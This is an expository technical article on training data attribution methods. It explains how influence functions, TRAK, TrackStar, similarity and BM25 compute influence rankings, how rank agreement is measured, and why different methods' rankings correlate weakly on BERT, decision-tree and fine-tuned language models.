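# Why influence rankings from different training data attribution methods correlate weakly, and how to choose a method

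## What an influence ranking is and how the main methods compute one

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes a model, its training set and one of the model's behaviours, such as its answer to a question, and scores every training example by its effect on that behaviour. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, choose data for further training, and check where a model's factual claims come from. Many methods exist, and they often rank the training examples quite differently for the same model and answer.

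A model that has to decide whether one sentence follows from another might wrongly conclude from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" that "The judge thanked the lawyer". A likely cause is that the sentences share nearly all their words, which the model has learned to treat as evidence that one follows from the other. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied such errors in BERT, an early transformer language model. They retrieved the training pairs ranked most responsible for each error, once by comparing the model's internal representations and once with influence functions, which use gradients. In the pair ranked first by Euclidean distance between representations, the word-overlap rate between the two sentences averaged 0.56. For influence functions it averaged 0.43, close to the 0.40 of randomly chosen pairs.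 Someone debugging the model would have a fair chance of noticing the model's reliance on shared words from the similarity list, but would probably miss it from the influence-function list.

### Queries, behaviour measures and signs

The query is the input or output whose dependence on the training data someone wants to explain, in this case the wrong answer about the judge. A method has to summarise the model's behaviour on the query as a single number, called the behaviour measure. This is usually the loss, which for a classifier or language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a given answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Other common choices are the logit, which is an answer's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and a margin, which is how far one answer leads its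 competitors.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns a real number for each training example. Sorting the examples by these numbers gives the influence ranking for that query. Each query has its own ranking, even on the same model. Many experiments rank only a sample of the candidates. For example, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared their methods on a sample of 500 training examples and 100 test inputs.

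The size of a score gives the strength of the effect, and its sign gives the direction. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) take a positive score to mean that the example reinforces the behaviour and a negative score to mean that it works against it. Examples with positive scores are usually called helpful and those with negative scores harmful, and some authors call the highest-ranked examples proponents. "Helpful" means helpful to the behaviour, so if the query is a wrong answer, the helpful examples are the ones that pushed the model towards the mistake.

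A training example with a strongly negative score is still relevant to the query. Park and colleagues show this with a BERT model that judges whether a passage answers a question. One of their queries asks about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne, and its correct label is yes. The highest-scoring training example is a question about the music at a nightclub, also labelled yes. The lowest-scoring one asks about the genre in which Madonna started out and is labelled no. Both are close to the query in subject, so the difference in their scores comes from their labels. Examples with no bearing on the query score near zero and fall somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

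Sign conventions vary, and a reader who overlooks this can mistake close agreement between rankings for a complete reversal. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts influence as positive when the change to the training data raises the behaviour measure. If the measure is the loss and the change is extra weight on an example, a positive number means the example is harmful. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how Wikipedia advocacy affects a language model's values, runs two methods with opposite conventions on the same documents. TrackStar gives the most influential documents its highest scores, while MAGIC gives them its most negative ones. In the formulas below, positive means helpful unless otherwise noted.

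### Methods that retrain the model

The most literal way to measure an example's effect is to take it out and train again. Write $\ell(q;\theta)$ for the loss on query $q$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without example $z_i$. The leave-one-out influence is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z_i,q)=\ell(q;\theta_{-i})-\ell(q;\theta).$$

Leave-one-out retraining removes a training example $z_i$, retrains the model on the remaining data with the same procedure, and measures the change in loss on the query. If the loss rises, the example was helpful. A full ranking takes one new training run for every example, which restricts the method to small models and small candidate sets. Today it is mainly used as a reference for scores that take less compute.

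Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022), remove many examples at once. The procedure draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, trains a model on each, and records the behaviour measure $f(q;\theta(S_j))$, typically a margin. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from the membership of the subsets:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\beta^{\top}\mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f(q;\theta(S_j))\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

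Here $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which examples subset $j$ contains, and the fitted coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of example $i$. The last term penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Park and colleagues say an accurate fit needs tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. They still treat datamodels as a kind of oracle because the scores predict well how a model will behave after training on a new subset.

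Data Shapley scores an example by how much adding it to a subset of the training data changes the behaviour measure, averaged over subsets with a fixed weight for each. *dattri*, a software library of attribution methods (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), omits Data Shapley because it requires repeated retraining, which is infeasible at large scale.

### Methods that work from gradients

Gradient methods replace most or all of this retraining with calculus. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each model parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. Each training step uses a gradient to move the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. The dot product of two examples' gradients, which multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results, is large and positive when a step that lowers the loss on one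 example also lowers it on the other.

That gives the simplest gradient score, the gradient dot product:

$$\mathrm{GradDot}(z_i,q)=\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

Its meaning follows from a single training step. A step on $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$, and the loss on the query changes by roughly $-\eta$ times the dot product. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a dot product of 5, the query's loss falls by about 0.05. The gradient cosine divides the same product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions count:

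$$\mathrm{GradCos}(z_i,q)=\frac{\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert}.$$

Both scores need only the finished model and one gradient for each example.

TracIn extends the calculation over the course of training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). The idea is that the query's loss falls from its value in the untrained model to its final value through a long series of steps, and one can credit each drop to the examples used in that step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a training picture of a zucchini, after which the model recognises zucchini better and its loss on a test image falls. Recording every step is impractical, so the common version uses a set $C$ of checkpoints, which are saved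 copies of the model from different moments in training. It weights each by the learning rate $\eta_t$ then in force:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,q)=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t).$$

With a single checkpoint, this reduces to the gradient dot product, up to a constant. MAGIC, a more recent method, also uses the training history. It saves the optimiser's state at every fine-tuning step and works backwards through the whole run to estimate how the query's loss would change without a given document.

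Influence functions add information about curvature. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017, according to the survey by Deng and colleagues. The curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The same small push from one example shifts the minimum much further where the loss surface is nearly flat than where it is steeply curved.

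Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the derivation. Suppose that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the total training loss is zero. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z_i$. The old parameters no longer satisfy the zero-gradient condition, and the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives the rate of movement, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Multiplying by the query's gradient turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss:

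$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i,q)=-\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

This number is the rate at which the query's loss changes as $z_i$ gains weight. When the loss is the behaviour measure, a negative value marks a helpful example, so a ranking with the most helpful examples first sorts these values in ascending order. Some papers omit the minus sign from the formula. Removing one of $n$ examples means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which cancels the minus sign and gives an estimate of the leave-one-out influence defined above.

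The inverse Hessian is hard to compute because a model with a hundred million parameters has a Hessian with ten thousand trillion entries. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimated that BERT's would take up about 12 petabytes. Practical versions therefore compute the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without storing the full matrix. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used, approximates the product through repeated updates. EK-FAC, now common for language models, treats each layer separately and approximates its block of the curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, these have two million entries instead of a trillion. Most versions also add a positive constant, called damping, to the matrix's diagonal, because the Hessian of a neural network may have no usable inverse.

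TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) starts from the observation that attribution is well understood for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Park and colleagues turn a neural network into an approximate logistic regression and apply the known formula. They first linearise the model around its final parameters, so that the gradient of each example's output plays the part of its input features. As the output they use the log-odds of the correct answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand while nearly preserving the dot products between gradients. Writing $\phi(z)$ for the shortened gradient, $\Phi$ for the matrix of shortened gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on $z_i$, the score from one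 model is

$$\mathrm{TRAK}(z_i,q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

The middle matrix serves as an inverse Hessian in the shortened space. The last factor is small for examples that the model predicts with confidence. TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, then sets the smallest scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that TRAK scores from 100 models were about as effective as datamodel scores from 50,000 models for finding image classifications that would flip if some training data were removed.

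TrackStar, introduced by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines several of these techniques to work at the scale of pretraining. It divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, as estimated by the optimiser during training, shortens the result to 65,536 entries by random projection, corrects it for curvature with a matrix built from gradients, and scales it to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, in effect a corrected gradient cosine. The projected gradient of a training example does not depend on the query, so they compute it once, store it and reuse it for every query. With these stored gradients, they ranked all 365 million passages of a 160-billion-token corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model.

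### Similarity and word overlap

The simplest scores make no attempt to model the effect of training. Hidden-state similarity takes the list of activations $h(z)$ that the model computes for an example, usually in its last or second-to-last layer, and compares it with that of the query. The comparison can be a dot product, a cosine or a negative distance:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(z_i,q)=\cos\bigl(h(q),h(z_i)\bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad -\lVert h(q)-h(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

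A separate embedding model, which converts text into vectors for search, can supply $h$ instead, but then the score does not depend on the model under study. High similarity does not guarantee a helpful effect. In one of Park and colleagues' examples from an image-and-caption model, TRAK gave a negative score to the query's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear.

BM25 is older still and comes from text search. It treats the query and each training example as unordered collections of words (Akyürek et al., *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, 2022). An example scores higher the more words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. BM25 uses only text, so two different models trained on the same corpus would have identical rankings for the same query. OLMoTrace, a related search tool, finds the longest passages of a model's output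 that occur word for word in the training corpus, but it does not estimate influence.

### Current use and cost

Most of these ideas are still in use, often in newer forms. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the gradient dot product and cosine, TracIn, EK-FAC, TRAK, TrackStar, hidden-state similarity and BM25 on a 4-billion-parameter language model. They also tested LoGra, a variant of influence functions with projected gradients, and SOURCE, which approximates the updates along the training run. Li and colleagues (2026) ran LiSSA on image classifiers. BM25 remains a standard baseline. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes it alongside hidden-state similarity, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes it alongside the text-embedding model Gecko. Leave-one-out retraining,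 datamodels and Data Shapley require too much compute to apply directly to the pretraining of large language models, so they are used in smaller experiments.

Even methods that retrain nothing can differ greatly in computing time. On a graphics card from 2015, Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test input for influence functions over the top five layers of BERT, less than a hundredth of a second over only the last layer, and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for similarity. For all 1,821 inputs of one test set, they put the five-layer version at six days and similarity at 0.2 seconds. Current hardware and approximations have made the slowest methods faster, but a method that needs a gradient for every training example still takes far more computation than a word index.

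| Method | Information used | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Training set and training procedure | One new training run per example |
| Datamodels | Outputs of models trained on random subsets | Tens to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| Data Shapley | Outputs of models trained on many subsets | Very many training runs |
| Influence functions (LiSSA, EK-FAC) | Final model, gradients, approximate inverse Hessian | No retraining; one gradient per example plus the curvature estimate |
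| Gradient dot product, gradient cosine | Final model and gradients | No retraining; one gradient per example |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints, learning rates, gradients | No retraining; one gradient per example at every checkpoint |
| TRAK | Projected gradients from several models | From a handful to about 100 trained models or checkpoints; one gradient per example for each |
| TrackStar | Final model, optimiser statistics, projected gradients | No retraining; one gradient per example, stored for reuse |
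| Hidden-state or embedding similarity | One vector per example | One forward pass per example |
| BM25 | Text only | A word index; no model |

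## How to measure agreement between two rankings

Suppose methods A and B have each scored the same $n$ training examples for the same query. Their scores have no common unit, so a gradient dot product of 0.003 cannot meaningfully be subtracted from a BM25 total of 12. The usual comparison therefore uses only the order of the examples. Users of explanation tools seem to do the same. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools that score a model's input features rather than its training examples. All but one said that the values from different tools were not directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs.

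### Measures of the whole ranking

Spearman's rho compares places. Let $d_i$ be the difference between example $i$'s place in ranking A and its place in ranking B. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Its formula squares each example's difference in rank, so one example that moves 100 places lowers rho as much as 100 examples that move 10 places each.

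Kendall's tau compares pairs. For every pair of examples, one checks whether both rankings put the same one first. If $C$ pairs pass this check and $D$ pairs fail it,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau has a plain reading. Without ties, every pair either passes or fails, so if $P$ is the share that passes, the share that fails is $1-P$. Then $\tau=P-(1-P)=2P-1$, and

$$P=\frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

A tau of 0.5 means that the two methods order 75% of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half, as random rankings would on average. Researchers who evaluate machine translation call $P$ "pairwise accuracy", and *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) contains the same derivation.

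Rho and tau usually have the same sign, but rho tends to be further from zero, so a rho from one study cannot be compared directly with a tau from another. Both weight all parts of the ranking equally, so swapping the examples in places 1 and 2 lowers each coefficient by exactly as much as swapping those in places 900,000 and 900,001.

### Measures of the head and of the sign

Top-k overlap ignores everything below place $k$. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked examples in A,

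$$\mathrm{overlap}_k=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Two unrelated rankings of $n$ examples share, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$, so any overlap should be compared with this chance level. An overlap of 10% is far above chance for the top 10 of a million examples, but equal to chance for the top 10 of 100. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ranked random subsets of the training data by how much removing each subset shifts a model's average output over many training runs, and again by how much it changes the variance of that output. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% in one experiment and 11% in another, close to the 10% expected by chance.

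Top-k overlap has a sharp edge, since an example in place $k+1$ counts for nothing. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, softens it. It takes the overlap at every depth $d$ and averages these values with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step down:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\mathrm{overlap}_d .$$

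RBO ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The user chooses $p$. The first ten depths receive 65% of the weight with $p=0.9$ and 99.9% with $p=0.5$, so an RBO value is hard to interpret unless $p$ is reported. For long lists, two random rankings of the same $n$ candidates have an expected RBO of roughly $1/(n(1-p))$, or 0.01 for a thousand candidates and $p=0.9$. Unlike rho and tau, RBO can compare lists that share only some of their items, which helps when two tools each return only the top 100 documents of a large corpus.

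Sign agreement asks whether the methods agree on direction. With $s_A(i)$ and $s_B(i)$ for the scores of example $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{sign}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}s_A(i)=\operatorname{sign}s_B(i)\bigr].$$

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines another version, which counts only the items that appear in both top-k lists with the same sign and divides by $k$. The chance level of the full version depends on how many scores are positive. If two unrelated methods each give 90% of the examples positive scores, they agree on 82% of the signs by chance. Adding a constant to all of one method's scores can also flip many signs without changing the ranking. Sign agreement has no useful meaning for BM25, which normally gives no negative scores. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the top 5% of two rankings overlapped by 79%, but only 57% of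 the signs matched.

### Two worked examples

Suppose two methods rank the same ten training examples. Ranking B puts the first three in the same places as ranking A and reverses the other seven. The differences in place for those seven are -6, -4, -2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and their squares sum to 112, so Spearman's $\rho=1-672/990=0.32$. The reversal changes the order of 21 pairs and leaves the other 24 unchanged, so Kendall's $\tau=3/45=0.07$. Both coefficients indicate weak agreement, but someone who reads only the top three examples would see the same three in the same order with either method.

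Suppose two rankings of 100 examples are identical except that the top five examples swap places with the next five, each group keeping its internal order. Ten examples move five places each, so the squared rank differences sum to 250 and $\rho=1-1500/999900=0.9985$. Only 25 of the 4,950 pairs change order, so tau is 0.99, but the top-5 overlap is zero.

| Measure | Ten examples, last seven reversed | A hundred examples, places 1–5 and 6–10 exchanged |
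|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.32 | 0.9985 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Pairs ordered alike | 53% | 99.5% |
| Top-3 overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Top-5 overlap | 60% | 0% |
| Top-10 overlap | 100% | 100% |
| RBO with $p=0.9$ | 0.89 | 0.51 |

(For the ten examples, the RBO treats agreement as complete from depth ten onwards.)

A single coefficient therefore cannot show whether two methods are interchangeable for the many uses that depend only on the top of the list. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues, for example, typically looked at the top five to ten features. For other uses, the overlap at a small $k$ would mislead. In the second case, someone who deletes the ten highest-ranked examples deletes the same ten with either method. The measures also diverge outside constructed cases. Li and colleagues report a pair of rankings with a tau of only 0.04 and a top-5%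 overlap of 38%, nearly eight times the chance level.

### Ties

The formulas for rho and tau above assume that no two examples have the same score, but attribution scores are often tied. BM25 gives zero to every text that shares no word with the query, and datamodels and TRAK set many scores to exactly zero. Sorting software often orders tied examples by their position in the dataset. Two rankings then list the examples tied in both in the same order, which makes them appear to agree more than they do. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found this inflation when comparing search-engine results with ties broken by document ID.

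The way ties are handled can change tau greatly. Suppose two methods give zero to the same 900 of 1,000 candidates and positive scores to the other 100, which they rank in exactly opposite orders. If dataset position breaks the ties, tau is 0.98. The two standard corrections are tau-a, which averages tau over all random ways of breaking the ties and gives 0.17 here, and tau-b, which also leaves tied pairs out of the denominator and gives 0.90. Corsi and Urbano explain that tau-a suits comparisons against a reference ranking, while tau-b suits comparisons in which neither ranking is the reference. Comparisons between two attribution methods are usually of the second kind, but tau-b is 0.90 in this example even though the methods rank all the positively scored candidates in opposite orders.

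Ties can also remove queries from a comparison. If a method gives all candidates the same score for a query, the correlation for that query is undefined and drops out of the average. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes this in translation evaluation. Rounding a metric's scores into coarse steps raised its average correlation, but partly because fewer groups of translations still had a defined correlation, so the averages before and after rounding covered different data.

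### Choices that change the number

Each influence ranking belongs to one query, so the natural procedure is to compute a coefficient for each query and then average them. Li and colleagues do this, as do Schoenegger and Roth (2026) in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The alternative is to pool all query-example pairs and compute a single coefficient, but this also measures whether the methods agree on which queries get high scores in general. A long query, for instance, shares more words with almost every text and so gets higher BM25 scores. Suppose two methods rank 100 candidates for each of ten queries. They order each query's candidates in exactly opposite ways, but both score all the second query's candidates above all the first's, all the third's above all the second's, and so on. Every per-query correlation is -1, yet the pooled rho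 is 0.98 and the pooled tau is 0.80.

Training examples that score high for every query can still inflate a correlation computed per query. If both methods favour the same ones, the pooled and per-query correlations both rise, even where the methods disagree about which examples matter for a particular query. Subtracting each example's average score over all queries before ranking shows how much agreement is left.

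**Signed or absolute scores.** Ranking by absolute score moves irrelevant examples from the middle to the bottom and puts helpful and harmful ones together at the top. TRAK ranked the question about Madonna's first genre last for the query about Lindisfarne, so ranking by absolute score would move it near the top. A similarity method would probably place it there too, because its subject is so close to the query's. Ranking by absolute score can therefore make gradient and similarity methods look more alike. In the extreme case, two methods that assign the same magnitudes with opposite signs have a correlation of -1 on signed scores and 1 on absolute ones. Schoenegger and Roth note that both definitions are valid for gradient methods, so anyone comparing methods has to state which one they use.

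When a comparison ranks only a sample of the training data, the coefficient depends on how the researchers chose that sample. A random sample consists mostly of examples with no bearing on the query. A random thousand examples from a corpus of a million will contain, on average, one of the thousand most influential. The coefficient then largely measures whether the methods agree on the order of examples that hardly matter.

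Preselecting candidates changes the figure just as strongly. Suppose ten examples are relevant to a query and both methods rank all ten first, but their orders are otherwise unrelated. Among 1,000 candidates, the expected tau is 0.02, although the top-10 overlap is 100%. With the ten relevant examples and only ten irrelevant ones, the expected tau is 0.53. With the ten relevant examples alone, it is zero. Two studies might therefore report 0.02 and 0.53 for the same two methods only because they preselected candidates differently.

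Averaging tau over queries can hide a relationship between two methods. If tau is 0.5 for half of the queries and -0.5 for the rest, the mean is zero, as it would be for unrelated methods, even though the two rankings are substantially correlated, positively or negatively, for every query.

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset. The average rank correlation between gradient-similarity methods and influence functions was negligible. But when the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, the predictions for these methods were usually good. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

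That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the formula for $P$, because a tau near zero for a query means the methods order only about half of that query's pairs the same way. The test's design may explain the discrepancy. For each query, it fits a separate logistic regression with a single weight, which can be negative. A perfectly reversed ranking therefore counts as perfectly predictable, and the accuracy is roughly $(1+|\tau|)/2$. An accuracy of 75% would fit a tau of 0.5 or -0.5, so strong correlations with opposite signs on different queries would produce both the high accuracy and the negligible mean. This explanation is an inference from the test's design, and Schoenegger and Roth do not propose it. A histogram of the per-query correlations would show whether it is correct.

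### What a comparison should report

- The number of candidates and queries, and how the researchers chose them.
- Whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, which sign means helpful, and how it handles ties.
- Rho or tau for each query, with the spread across queries as well as the mean.
- Top-k overlap at the $k$ that the intended use requires, next to the chance level $k/n$.
- Sign agreement, if both methods produce meaningful signs.
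- The same figures for each method compared with itself after retraining with a new seed, since training noise limits how high any correlation can go.

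## How much the methods agree when compared directly

Most evaluations compare attribution methods by their performance on a task, such as finding mislabelled examples. Two methods can do equally well on such a task while ranking the training examples very differently, and only a handful of studies compare the rankings themselves. In these studies, gradient scores and similarity scores rarely correlate strongly on language models. Agreement among gradient methods varies much more from study to study.

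### BERT classifiers

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, where the task is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They computed Spearman's rho between each pair of methods for every test input and averaged the results.

Influence functions and the gradient dot product gave similar rankings, although only influence functions use the Hessian. The gradient cosine and relative influence, a variant of influence functions that divides out the length of the curvature-corrected gradients, also gave similar rankings. Influence functions computed on BERT's last linear layer gave nearly the same ranking as those computed on its top five layers. Rankings by hidden-state similarity correlated only modestly with the gradient-based rankings.

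The formulas explain part of that gap. For the last linear layer, the gradient of an example's loss is the product of two vectors: the hidden state $h(z)$ that enters the layer, and the error $e(z)$, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. Leaving out the bias term, the gradient dot product becomes

$$\mathrm{GradDot}(z_i,q)=\bigl(e(q)^{\top}e(z_i)\bigr)\,\bigl(h(q)^{\top}h(z_i)\bigr).$$

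The second factor is a hidden-state similarity score. In a task with two labels, the first factor is positive if the example and the query have the same label and negative if they do not. Dividing out the lengths leaves

$$\mathrm{GradCos}(z_i,q)=\pm\cos\bigl(h(q),h(z_i)\bigr),$$

with a plus sign for matching labels. Suppose all the cosines are positive, half of the training examples share the query's label, and similarity has nothing to do with the label. Both methods then put the same-label examples in the same order. The gradient cosine moves all the other examples to the bottom and reverses their order, which brings the expected Kendall's tau down to zero. So two scores that differ only in a sign can look unrelated over the whole ranking.

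Rankings also depend on whether a method normalises vector length. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the training examples themselves as queries and checked whether each method ranked each example as the most influential for itself. On SST-2, the hidden-state cosine did so every time and the gradient cosine 96% of the time. Without normalisation, the rates were 0.7% for the hidden-state dot product and 0.01% for the gradient dot product. Influence functions and the gradient dot product did poorly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked at the top whatever the query.

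Their word-overlap test divides the methods the same way. In the training pairs ranked first, the overlap rate was 0.56 for the hidden-state cosine and 0.55 for the gradient cosine, but 0.44 and 0.43 for the corresponding dot products. In both experiments, dividing out vector length made more difference than the choice between gradients and hidden states.

### Different lists, similar effects

To test the rankings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples for each of 50 test inputs, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the originally predicted class. A larger drop suggests that the method found examples the prediction depended on.

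| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | -0.028 | -0.021 | -0.039 | -0.029 |
| Hidden states, Euclidean distance | -0.028 | -0.540 | -0.102 | -0.266 |
| Hidden states, cosine | -0.072 | -0.430 | -0.088 | -0.306 |
| Hidden states, dot product | -0.059 | -0.513 | -0.106 | -0.273 |
| Influence functions | -0.054 | -0.526 | -0.042 | -0.407 |
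| Relative influence | -0.071 | -0.537 | -0.068 | -0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | -0.058 | -0.516 | -0.022 | -0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | -0.082 | -0.528 | -0.030 | -0.279 |

With 500 examples removed from SST-2, Euclidean similarity did as well as influence functions, although the two rankings correlated only modestly. This did not hold on MNLI, where removing the top 500 by influence functions or the gradient dot product lowered the probability by 0.41 to 0.45, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for similarity. With 50 removed from MNLI, similarity lowered the probability more than the other two methods, and influence functions did about as well as random removal. The random results have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so many of the differences at 50 are too small to interpret.

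The test is also coarse. The 500 examples make up 7% of the SST-2 training set, and a drop of 0.54 is enough to overturn a confident prediction, so a better list has little room to produce a larger drop. Removing either of two different sets of relevant examples can also overturn the same prediction. Similar drops therefore suggest that both lists contain useful examples, but they give little information about whether the lists contain the same ones.

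### Decision trees

*On Representational and Functional Alignment*, by Schoenegger and Roth, counts *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) among the few earlier direct comparisons. Gradient-boosted decision trees are series of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each tree sorts examples into groups called leaves, and the model makes a prediction by adding up the values of the leaves an example falls into. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared eight attribution methods on 22 tabular data sets and four tree libraries, but ran the two slowest methods on only 13 of the data sets. They computed rank correlations for 100 test examples per data set.

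One group of methods with similar rankings included both BoostIn, a gradient method adapted from TracIn, and TreeSim, a pure similarity score. The two agreed much more closely than gradient and similarity methods did in BERT, and their definitions probably explain why. BoostIn gives an example a non-zero score only if it shares a leaf with the query in at least one tree, and TreeSim counts shared leaves. TreeSim also makes the score positive if the labels match and negative if they differ, which hidden-state similarity does not do.

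Leave-one-out retraining was the only method in the study that measures the effect of a single removal exactly, but it did not correlate highly with any other method. Brophy and colleagues investigated this by removing examples one at a time. Removing leave-one-out's top-ranked example raised the query's loss more than removing any other method's top-ranked example. But removing its top two examples had a smaller effect, on average, than removing the top one alone.

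Leave-one-out scores differ from those of most other methods because they include changes in the structure of the trees. Removing a single example can change how a tree divides the data, so after the first removal, the remaining leave-one-out scores no longer describe the current model. Most of the other methods assume that the structure stays fixed. Their rankings miss the largest effects of removing single examples but better predict the effect of removing a group. Several methods can therefore agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence that their scores are accurate for any one example.

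### Twelve methods on fine-tuned language models

Schoenegger and Roth made the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned seven Qwen, OLMo and Llama base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five data sets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. All 35 runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They compared 12 attribution methods from four families.

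- Gradients: the raw gradient dot product, a version with gradients scaled to length one, a version adjusted for the Adam optimiser, and influence functions.
- Internal states: the last token's hidden state, the average hidden state, and a summary of the attention patterns.
- Text embeddings from two separate models.
- Word overlap: BM25 and two related scores.

They compared the methods in three ways. The first looks only at how each method represents documents as vectors. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are matrices with one row per document, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

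$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert R_A^{\top}R_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R_A^{\top}R_A\rVert_F\,\lVert R_B^{\top}R_B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if both methods give the same pattern of similarities between documents, up to scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The second measure is the rank correlation of the scores for each query. The third is the accuracy with which one method's scores predict which of two documents the other will rank higher.

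The gradient methods formed one group and the two embedding models formed another when agreement was measured by CKA or pairwise accuracy. Under rank correlation, only the embedding models agreed clearly with each other, and the correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 0.65 paired a word-overlap score with a text embedding.

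To check whether these patterns were stable, Schoenegger and Roth sorted the methods into a tree for each model and task, joining the most similar methods first, and correlated the trees. With rank correlation as the measure, trees for different base models on the same task correlated at 0.74 to 0.95, and trees for different tasks on the same base model correlated at 0.71 to 0.79. The grouping therefore depends little on which of these models is used and slightly more on the task. All the gradients came from LoRA parameters, so it is unknown whether the grouping would hold for full fine-tuning or pretraining.

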